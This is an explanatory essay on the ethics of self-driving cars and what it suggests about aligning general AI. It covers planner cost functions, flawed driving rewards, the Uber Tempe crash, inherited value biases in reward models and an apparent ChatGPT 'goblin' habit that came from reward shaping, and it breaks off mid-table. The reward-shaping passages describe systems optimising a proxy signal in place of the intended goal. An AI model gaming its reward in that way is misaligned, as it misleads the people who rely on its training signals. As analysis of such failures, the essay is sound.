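# What the ethics of self-driving cars can teach about aligning general AI

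## How a self-driving car decides, and what aligning a general AI system means

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, which Waymo claims for its taxis, the car drives with nobody at the wheel, but only under certain conditions. For about a decade, philosophers, engineers and regulators have argued over which values these cars should act on and who may choose them. Similar questions now arise about general AI systems, such as language-model agents, which people use for many kinds of task that their developers did not list in advance. How much of that debate applies to general AI depends on how each kind of system decides what to do.

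### One decision, step by step

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) uses the example of a car approaching a crosswalk while a person stands at the kerb to show how much a human driver does without noticing. A self-driving car's sensors must detect that something is there. Its software must then recognise it as a pedestrian, predict whether the pedestrian will step into the road, and slow or stop the car in time. Many cars combine several sensors. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed through fog or heavy rain that obscures a camera's view.

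The prediction goes to the planner. In the traditional design, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lays out, planning has three levels. Path planning finds the way from origin to destination, behaviour planning picks a manoeuvre (yield, follow, change lane), and motion planning turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory that the car can physically follow. To choose between candidates the planner uses a cost function, a formula that scores possible actions so that the system picks the one with the lowest score. Distance, comfort, energy use, safety and the probability of a collision all appear among its usual ingredients. In the simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

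J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory, each c measures one thing about it, such as delay or collision risk, and each weight w sets how much that thing counts.

Some made-up numbers show the formula at work. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 points, each second of delay 1 point, and hard braking 3. If the car holds its speed it has a 1 percent chance of hitting the person, for an expected cost of 10. Easing off cuts the chance to 0.1 percent and loses two seconds, which comes to 3. Braking to a halt removes the risk but loses six seconds and jolts the passenger, which comes to 9. So the car eases off. A fraction of a second later the person steps off the kerb, the chance of a collision while merely easing off jumps to 5 percent, the cost of that option rises to 52, and braking wins. The car never commits itself to a whole trajectory. It carries out the first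 moments of one, takes in fresh sensor data and scores the options again, many times a second. (Had a collision cost 100 points, the car would have held its speed in the first round, which is a hint of how values can hide in a weight.)

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes this loop with a standard piece of decision mathematics, the partially observed Markov decision process. A chess program sees the whole board. A car does not see the whole street: other objects block the view, sensors have a limited range, and each reading is slightly stale by the time the computer has processed it. The software therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. A policy maps beliefs to actions, and the best policy is the one that maximises the expected sum of rewards,

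E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed. Exact solutions quickly become intractable, so engineers approximate, and with the approximation goes any guarantee that the chosen action is the best one.

Roff expected carmakers to build on these processes explicitly. The industry has since moved towards large learned networks, but her description of the task still fits well. She described it as a long series of linked choices, made under uncertainty and guided by a signal that engineers chose.

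### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, each part of the loop above is separate software. That makes faults easier to trace, since an engineer can look at the perception module's output and see whether the error began there. The drawback is that each module passes on only part of the information it had, and errors accumulate along the chain, as Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Prospective Role of Foundation Models in Advancing Autonomous Vehicles*.

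End-to-end systems address both complaints through training. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term for systems in which developers optimise the whole mapping from driving inputs to outputs as one learned system, with a driving action or a planned motion as the final objective. According to *DriveSuprim* (2025), most such systems learn by imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce an expert's driving from recordings. A few learn by reinforcement in simulation, where the software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Others generate many candidate trajectories and score them against safety measures, so a learned system can still include the scoring step.

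Waymo and Tesla lead the American market, and both now train end to end, though their systems differ. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had around 4,000 robotaxis in the United States in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles on the Texas register by November, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

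Tesla uses a single network, which Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, described in a talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). The network takes in video from eight cameras, sound, navigation instructions and the car's speed, and it outputs the next steering angle and the next acceleration or braking. He estimates that thirty seconds of past input amounts to about two billion tokens, or units of data, which the network must reduce to those two numbers. He uses the example of a puddle to argue against modules. Suppose one rule is to stay out of the oncoming lane and another is to avoid puddles. When the two conflict, the right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the road is visible far enough ahead to tell. Elluswamy calls this a "tiny trolley problem" and thinks that independent rules cannot solve it.

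Waymo also lets training signals flow through its whole model, but the model has intermediate stages that people can read. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A second, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that engineers and other software can check. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a hard backstop that tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

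Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, claimed in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios pointed out that Waymo, with its head start, would benefit from the standards it recommends. Tesla denies that its network is a black box, saying engineers can attach probes that reconstruct the scene in three dimensions or put the network's reasoning into words. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that both sides exaggerate the difference between their approaches, since "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and a system trained that way can still have modules.

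One difference matters a good deal for questions about values, though. Engineers can write a limit into Waymo's checking layer, whereas a single network has to learn its priorities from the data or the rewards. Elluswamy treats this as an advantage. Understanding AI reports that he told one audience that "codifying human values was really difficult", and Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* covers a post in which he wrote that cars trained on human data learn values in line with human ones. That is a company's claim about its own product, and driving data can show only what drivers do, which may differ from what they or anyone else would endorse.

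### What alignment means

Elluswamy's post borrows its vocabulary from wider research on value alignment. Value alignment means making a system act in accordance with human values, and it includes deciding which values and whose. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces concern about alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they want. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some papers define alignment only as matching a machine's objective function to a person's. McKinlay and colleagues prefer to define it as an ongoing process between people and machines that must also balance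 the conflicting demands of different groups.

Value specification is the part of alignment that involves stating, in rules, numbers or training data, what the system should treat as better or worse. Self-driving cars provide examples of all three. Waymo's traffic-law checks are rules, the weights in a cost function are numbers, and Tesla's clips of human drivers are training data.

Developers of general systems use the same three forms in different proportions. Wu and colleagues describe how ChatGPT was trained. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they ask raters which of several answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Developers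 have since added written principles, such as those OpenAI publishes in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. An AI model can do part of the rating by judging answers against such a document.

The reward model does roughly the same job in training a chatbot as a cost function does in a self-driving car's planner. Both turn "better" into a number that software can optimise. This comparison is an inference from how the two work, and it is limited because a reward model's priorities are harder to inspect. An engineer can read and debate the named terms in a planner's cost function, such as delay or collision risk, whereas a reward model is a network whose priorities come from thousands of separate judgements that nobody has summarised in an explicit statement.

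Stating values well is only part of alignment. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that keep learning after release and name four challenges: who may legitimately choose the values; which values to choose when a short list is vague and a long one contradicts itself; how to keep up as values change; and whether anyone can encode them in full, with their background assumptions and exceptions. They conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice. The four challenges make a strong case that misalignment will keep occurring, but it is much harder to show from a list of difficulties that full alignment is impossible in theory.

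McKinlay and colleagues quote earlier work saying that a wider range of actions and a wider domain make good behaviour harder to ensure and failures more damaging. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives growing capability and autonomy as reasons why alignment matters more for AI than for older technology. Gabriel and Ghazavi give self-driving cars as an example of a machine that can carry a richer set of values than a hammer can. But when they ask whether an AI system could be compassionate, they mean a standing disposition across all sorts of circumstances, as opposed to a subset of decisions inside a defined action space. A self-driving car's decisions about steering, accelerating and braking look very much like the latter.

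### From the trolley to the model problem

The debate about self-driving cars drew on the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 in a discussion of abortion and the doctrine of double effect. That doctrine holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the problem from 1976. In the version Roff calls Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless an observer diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Bridge, the observer can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, yet most people accept the first and object to the second, and philosophers wanted to know why. A trolley case is a thought experiment in which every available action harms someone and the agent must choose whom. In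 the 2010s, the prospect of driverless cars seemed to give the puzzle a practical use, since a car about to crash might have to hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger, and somebody would have programmed or trained it beforehand. LaCroix counts dozens of articles that cite Foot in connection with autonomous vehicles, and people around the world made such choices in an online survey called the Moral Machine.

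Whether self-driving cars can teach us about general AI depends on whether driving is a good model problem, which is a simpler case that keeps the features that matter in a harder one. Aircraft engineers, for example, test small wings in wind tunnels. If a small wing has the same shape as the full-sized one, and the engineers match the ratio between the air's inertia and its stickiness, the air flows around both wings in the same way. If they don't match that ratio, even accurate measurements of the small wing may mislead them about the full-sized one.

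Results from self-driving cars need the same scrutiny. For each one, we should ask whether the mechanism that produced it also operates in general AI systems and, if so, whether the known differences between the two kinds of system change the conclusion. A shared vocabulary isn't enough to settle either question. Few authors compare the two at length, and most of the literature on self-driving cars covers only driving, so applying its results to general systems relies largely on inference, and each inference needs its own argument.

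Three lessons from self-driving cars may apply to general AI. First, a system can have implicit values, which are priorities it acts on because of a design or training choice, although nobody stated them as values. Second, the power to set a system's values does not by itself make it legitimate for a company to choose them, which is why Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair. Third, rare, vivid dilemmas tend to draw attention away from the small risks a system distributes in routine operation.

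But self-driving cars and general AI systems differ in three ways. First, a car works within an operational design domain, the specified roads, speeds, weather and places its developer built it for, while a general system is given tasks that nobody listed in advance. Second, driving appears to have a clear objective, to arrive without hurting anyone, while many requests to a general system have no agreed measure of success. Third, a regulator can compare a car's crash rate with that of human drivers, but for much of what general systems do, nobody has measured how often people make mistakes.

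## Values set by weights, omissions and training data

In the crosswalk example, cutting the collision penalty from 1,000 points to 100 was enough to make the car hold its speed towards a person at the kerb. An engineer could choose 100 without believing that pedestrians matter less. Perhaps at 1,000 the car kept stopping for people waiting for a bus, and lowering the penalty fixed this. The car would still give pedestrians' safety a lower priority. Researchers who train driving software with rewards publish their formulas, so driving offers an unusually clear record of how such implicit values arise.

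### Weights and the price of a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers in which software learns to drive from rewards. It examines ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the people who built the systems. The review is now dated, since it covers research systems only up to about 2020. Many of those systems never left a simulator, and carmakers rarely publish the equivalent numbers for cars on the road.

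A weight means something only next to the other weights, so a reward function is easiest to read as a list of exchange rates. In one simulator the car gained 0.5 points for overtaking and lost 10 for a collision, which means that twenty overtakings paid for a crash. In another system, hitting a pedestrian cost 100 and so did overlapping the sidewalk. The paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator, gave the car one point per metre of progress and charged 0.00002 for going from no collision damage to the maximum. Total damage therefore weighed as much as a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. (In all three a collision also ended the trip, so the car lost whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. With CARLA's weights that loss does nearly all the work, and a crash just short of the destination costs very little.)

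Probably nobody meant these numbers as valuations. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained the car, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or the terms, and trained it again. The final weights are the ones that got one learning algorithm to behave acceptably in one setting. Knox and colleagues object that the statement of a problem should not change to suit a candidate solution, and that the tuned weights then apply in situations where nobody has tried them.

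Their paper offers eight sanity checks for reward functions, and two of them make an implicit value measurable. One compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anybody would rank the parked car higher. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough information to calculate both scores, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. This is usually because the moving car collects points for speed or progress during the first half of the trip, the parked car collects none or loses points as time passes, and the collision penalty is too small to cancel the difference.

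The other check measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. Write G for the total score of a trip. If a crash scores lower than staying parked, and staying parked scores lower than arriving, there is some probability of success p at which driving and staying parked come out equal:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash at mid-trip −90. If p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked score the same when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. On a 10 km route, those nine trips cover 90 km and the failed one adds 5, so the break-even rate is one crash every 95 km. Any car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

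With parking worth 0, the distance per crash equals (C/S + ½) × L, where C is the size of the crash penalty, S the reward for success and L the length of the route. Requiring 1,000,000 km per crash on the same 10 km route takes a C/S of about 100,000, which means a penalty of about 1,000,000 when the reward is 10. An engineer who types −90 because it looks large beside 10 has accepted a crash every 95 km, though that figure appears nowhere in the code.

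None of the nine reward functions set a safety standard higher than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have been acceptable. The benchmark is rough, because it multiplies the crash rate of the youngest drivers by 37 to account for alcohol, but an error of a few times in either direction would not close a 2,000-fold gap. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to one of the nine systems, which was built for a racing game.

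Small crash penalties have a reasonable defence. A car that is still learning crashes constantly, and if each crash loses a million points, the algorithm may learn that never moving scores best. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well, or raise the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value at the end of training. That seems right. The small penalty was chosen to keep an untrained car moving, but it stayed in the formula after the car had learned to drive, when it was the system's only measure of how bad a crash is.

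Later work has improved some of the terms without settling how to weigh them. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found penalties that depend on who or what the car hits, penalties that grow with the square of the car's speed, and penalties that apply before any collision, when the time to a possible one runs short. One of the 2019 systems in the earlier review already used the speed-squared penalty. They also cite a dozen papers that use the simplest rule, a fixed penalty for any collision, so a scrape at walking pace is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. They repeat the warning that a car blocked by an obstacle may drive into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for crashing. They say the field still lacks a standard definition of safety that a reward function could use, and they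 ask for a framework to validate rewards before training.

Knox and colleagues had suggested a more direct remedy, which was to express every term in money. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death this way, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. People may dislike such a price, but they can see and debate it.

### Omissions and shaping rewards

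A designer can also set a value by leaving something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Knox and colleagues quote, says that omitting an attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. In a weighted sum this is literally true, because a missing term has weight zero. Suppose the formula rewards progress and has no term for the passenger's comfort. Then any jolt that saves a tenth of a second raises the score, however violent it is, and an optimiser will find all such trade-offs. Nine of the papers in the 2024 review had no comfort term. A formula that penalises only collisions has a more serious gap, since it gives the same score for passing a cyclist at ten centimetres as at two metres.

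Reward shaping, by contrast, adds terms that are not part of the goal. It rewards behaviour thought to help, rather than the outcome the designer wants, usually because the outcome comes too late or too rarely to learn from. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed did this, and found two more arguable. Cars in these papers gained points for passing other vehicles, or lost them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, or steering anything but straight. These are fair rules of thumb, but each also becomes a small value of its own, and it is easy to think of cases where it does harm. For example, a car that loses points for changing lanes has a reason to stay next to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The team behind the racing game reported that its cars failed to find the best line partly because they kept returning to the middle of the track.

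Every term in a reward function competes with the others, so even a term for fuel could keep a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues argue that trading fuel against safety, at the correct weights, raises the overall value of the trip, because people want both. Staying in the middle of the lane is useful only as a means, so when an optimiser does more of it at the expense of something people do want, the trip gets worse even though the score improves.

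The best-known safe way to shape a reward gives each state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the car moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount from the reward formula in the previous section. The car gets a bonus for reaching a promising state and loses it on leaving, so it gains nothing by driving in circles to collect the same progress reward. This method guarantees that shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Eight of the ten systems that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping, but none of the eight papers offered this guarantee or any other. The papers also didn't separate the shaping terms from the true reward, so a reader cannot tell which terms defined the goal and which only guided learning.

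### Learning from human drivers

A network that copies human drivers doesn't need a list of weights, which is a large part of its appeal to Tesla, but it still acquires priorities. In the simplest kind of imitation, training adjusts the network to shrink the average gap between its output and what the recorded drivers did. Suppose seven drivers in ten pass a cyclist at 1 metre and three in ten leave 1.5 metres. A network that minimises the squared gap, and can't tell the two groups apart, settles on the average of 1.15 metres, which no driver or engineer chose. If the company had used clips from only the more careful three, the network would have settled on 1.5 metres. Deciding whose driving goes into the training set therefore sets a value, even if the person deciding thinks of it as data cleaning.

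Averaging also weights each situation by how often it occurs, so hours of empty motorway outweigh the few seconds in which a child runs after a ball, unless developers correct the balance. A plain measure of distance from the recorded path counts driving half a metre too close to the kerb and half a metre too close to a cyclist as equal mistakes. This is the same omission problem as in the reward, but in the training objective. These problems follow from simple imitation, and a particular company's cars may behave differently, since developers can give rare scenes extra weight, and some score the network's candidate trajectories against separate safety measures.

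Another method infers a reward function from recordings of drivers. It assumes that the drivers were maximising something and searches for the weights that would make their driving optimal. Knox and colleagues point out that in the traditional form of this method an engineer still chooses the list of attributes, so anything left off it still gets a weight of zero. They also see no obvious way to check a learned reward without already knowing the right one, and suggest running the sanity checks on it as a partial test. If the recorded drivers habitually speed, the method will correctly infer that they put a low weight on the speed limit, whether or not anyone thinks the car should do the same.

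### The Tempe crash

Priorities can also enter through parts of the software that contain no reward. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving unit had converted into a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The account below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

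The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two, and later briefly classified her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane like a vehicle. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross the road except at a crosswalk. Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its test operators met jaywalkers routinely and rehearsed the encounter in training with motorised dummies, but nobody had built that knowledge into the prediction software.

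With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software detected that she was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking force that built up faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the human operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. The software then did not apply the maximum permitted braking, because it was designed to do so only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

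Uber's reason for the one-second delay was false alarms. Software that mistakes a harmless object for a hazard may brake violently for nothing, and that is dangerous too. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were other vehicles running into the back of them, though the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these. The trade-off has a simple form. Let q be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm that braking now would prevent, and F the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is worthwhile when

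q · H > (1 − q) · F

During the one second of suppression, no value of q was high enough to make the car brake hard. That rule is defensible only if H is small, which it is only if somebody else is about to brake. So the rule depended on an attentive operator. The operator in the car spent about a third of the time it was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, including five of the last six seconds. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

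Uber had also set the Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

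The NTSB named the operator's distraction, not the software, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the woman's decision to cross there and weak state supervision as contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticised combining this with a design that did not brake when braking could only reduce harm. A badly chosen value therefore does not fully explain her death. But the logs show that the system consistently favoured smooth running over abrupt braking, as a result of several choices that each had an engineering reason.

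Uber reversed most of them. Its software stopped suppressing braking, braked hard even when that could only soften a crash, kept an object's history when the label changed, and allowed for jaywalking. It also let braking build up four times as fast, because under the old limit the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, more time than it had before impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so it is unclear whether the old trade-off was unnecessary or the lower speed made it easier to avoid.

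### Unintended values in language models

The reward model, a chatbot's rough counterpart to a planner's cost function, learns from pairs of answers. A rater marks one of the two as better, and training widens the gap between their scores. In the usual form, the predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Only the differences that turn up in those pairs shape it. A rater who prefers an answer because it is correct and one who prefers it because it is flattering leave the same mark in the data. And where the pairs contain no information, nothing pushes the reward model away from where it started, which is usually an existing language model.

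*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of that starting point survives. The researchers gave reward models a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama put "Freedom" first, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study covered ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, and used psychologists' word lists to sort the answers. Llama-based models leaned towards agency, which includes values such as success, ability and freedom, while Gemma-based models leaned towards communion, which includes love,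 family and friendship. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, and the same leaning appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models before any preference training.

To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Across runs of different sizes, more data narrowed the gap further, and the two came close together at roughly 100,000 pairs. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

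So the people who supplied the preferences did not choose "Freedom" or "Love", and very likely nobody at Meta or Google did either. These are implicit values in the same sense as CARLA's 0.00002. But the evidence is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns the ranking of single words, with some earlier support from longer answers, and ranking words is very different from handling someone's money as an agent. The study also measures what remains after the raters' influence, without examining who the raters were.

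The mathematics of this training shows why leftovers matter. In the idealised form that Christian and colleagues start from, the finished model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

where π_base is the language model before this stage, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If two answers get the same reward and the base model was twice as likely to give the first, the finished model is still twice as likely to give it. Pretraining enters the formula twice, directly through π_base and again through r, because the reward model inherited its leanings from a language model too.

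Omitting a value therefore affects a self-driving car's planner and a language model differently. A planner with no term for comfort will give up any amount of comfort for a small gain elsewhere, which tends to produce extreme behaviour that testers can spot. When some aspect of a language model's behaviour doesn't affect its reward, the model does whatever its training text made likely, at least as long as the training method keeps it close to how it behaved before reward training. The resulting behaviour looks ordinary, so it is harder to notice that no one chose it.

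Shaping carries over more directly to general AI, as an example from OpenAI shows. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. A reward signal intended to pick out good answers in that style had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many per response as all other settings. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and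 it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy setting.

The model learned its fondness for goblins in the same way that the car learned to keep returning to the middle of the track, though such a fondness is hardly a moral value. In both cases designers rewarded a sign of good performance, and the system learned to produce that sign. Unlike in the driving cases, the effect then spread. A lane-centring reward affects how a car sits in its lane, whereas a reward meant for one style of conversation changed answers to people who had never selected that style, and the change persisted after the feature that caused it was gone. OpenAI could trace the problem because "goblin" is a rare word and easy to count. A slight increase in deference, or in willingness to take risks with a user's savings, would be harder to trace because it would leave no such marker.

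A reward model is harder to inspect than a written formula. Knox and colleagues used a page of formulas and some correspondence to establish that seven reward functions scored a crash above staying parked, without having to run the cars. Christian and colleagues had to score whole vocabularies and train new models to establish a leaning toward one group of words over another. The difference is one of degree, and it doesn't cleanly separate cars from chatbots. An end-to-end driving network is as hard to read as a reward model, and Uber's trade-off was spread over several rules rather than written in a single formula.

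Researchers are also finding ways to interpret the internal activity of reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model fitted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity down into many separate features. Another language model then generates a description of each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature responded to privacy, respect and responsible communication, and its activity rose with human preference. A feature described this way is closer to a named term in a cost function, although the description comes from a second model and may be wrong.

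Some of the driving tests need no such access. A pair of answers that nearly everyone would rank the same way can expose a faulty reward model, just as comparing the crashed car with the parked car exposed faulty driving rewards. The indifference point is harder to transfer because it needs a safe default, which declining a request might sometimes provide, and a risk that people can state as a rate, as they can for driving with kilometres per crash.

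## Motion planners that state how risk is shared

The driving rewards in the previous section implied a value for a crash that their designers hadn't meant to state, and Knox and colleagues had to calculate it afterwards. Other engineers have tried to make such judgments openly and write them into the formula. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a planner whose cost function has separate terms for the total risk to everyone on the road, how unequally that risk falls, the worst harm anyone might suffer, and who created the danger. They worry that carmakers will otherwise protect their customers by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk, and they designed the planner to follow the recommendations of a European Commission expert group.

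### From candidate paths to a choice

The software generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability p of a collision multiplied by the harm H the collision would cause. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts everyone else's most likely path, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it.

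Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change someone's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, that change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between them. The square root is the speed at which the two meet, and the fraction gives the lighter party more of the jolt. If a 1,500 kg car meets a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle at 10 m/s, the car's speed changes by about 0.6 m/s and the cyclist's by about 9.4. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts the change into the probability of a serious injury:

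H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The c's are fitted constants, one of which depends on where the vehicle is struck. One curve applies to people inside vehicles and another to pedestrians and cyclists.

This step involves several value judgements. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, gender and damage to property, and they decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. Geisslinger (2024) explains in his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, that a blow to the driver's side looks worse in crash records than the same blow to the other side because the passenger seat is often empty. The planner corrects for this by treating the two sides as equal.

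The chances of hitting a cyclist at successive moments are not independent, so the planner takes the highest value of p · H along the path as the cyclist's risk. It then sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It always picks from the best level that contains a path. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum risk, the car stays behind them. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner chooses among them by risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress.

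The paper sets no figure for this maximum. It points out that speed limits already trade risk against mobility, though without a stated level of risk. The planner picks the lowest-cost path from those that remain, the car follows it for one time step, and the planner starts again.

### The cost of risk

For a path with n road users whose risks are R₁ to Rₙ, the terms are:

- total risk, J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
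- equality, J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users
- the worst-off, J_M = (the largest H)^k, with k at least 1
- responsibility, J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r at least 0 and below 1

The worst-off term does not include probability. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which ranks arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. The exponent k shrinks the term because harms are much larger numbers than risks.

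The planner gives less weight to the risk of road users who bear responsibility for it. A cyclist who runs a red light, for example, gets a positive responsibility value, r. Cars and trucks always have a small r, because their mass brings most of the danger into traffic. The rule is partly meant to discourage people from counting on a car to stop when they step in front of it. The dissertation concedes that people may see the reduced weight as punishment.

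The dissertation combines the terms as

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B / n)·J_R

and the last term needs care. One copy of the 2022 paper prints J_B there instead of J_R, which would make the total-risk term cancel itself. The copy that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R, as the text requires. Neither copy divides by n, however, and that matters more than the misprint. Without the division, the first and last terms together multiply a person's risk by w_B · (1/n − r). With two road users and an r of 0.6, this is negative, so the planner would gain by putting the rule-breaker in more danger. The dissertation warns against exactly this outcome. With its version the multiplier is w_B · (1 − r) / n, which never falls below zero.

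### A worked example

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on path A or path B, and nobody has broken a rule. These are invented risks:

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Average (J_B) | Gap (J_E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.0035 | 0.00375 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.001 |

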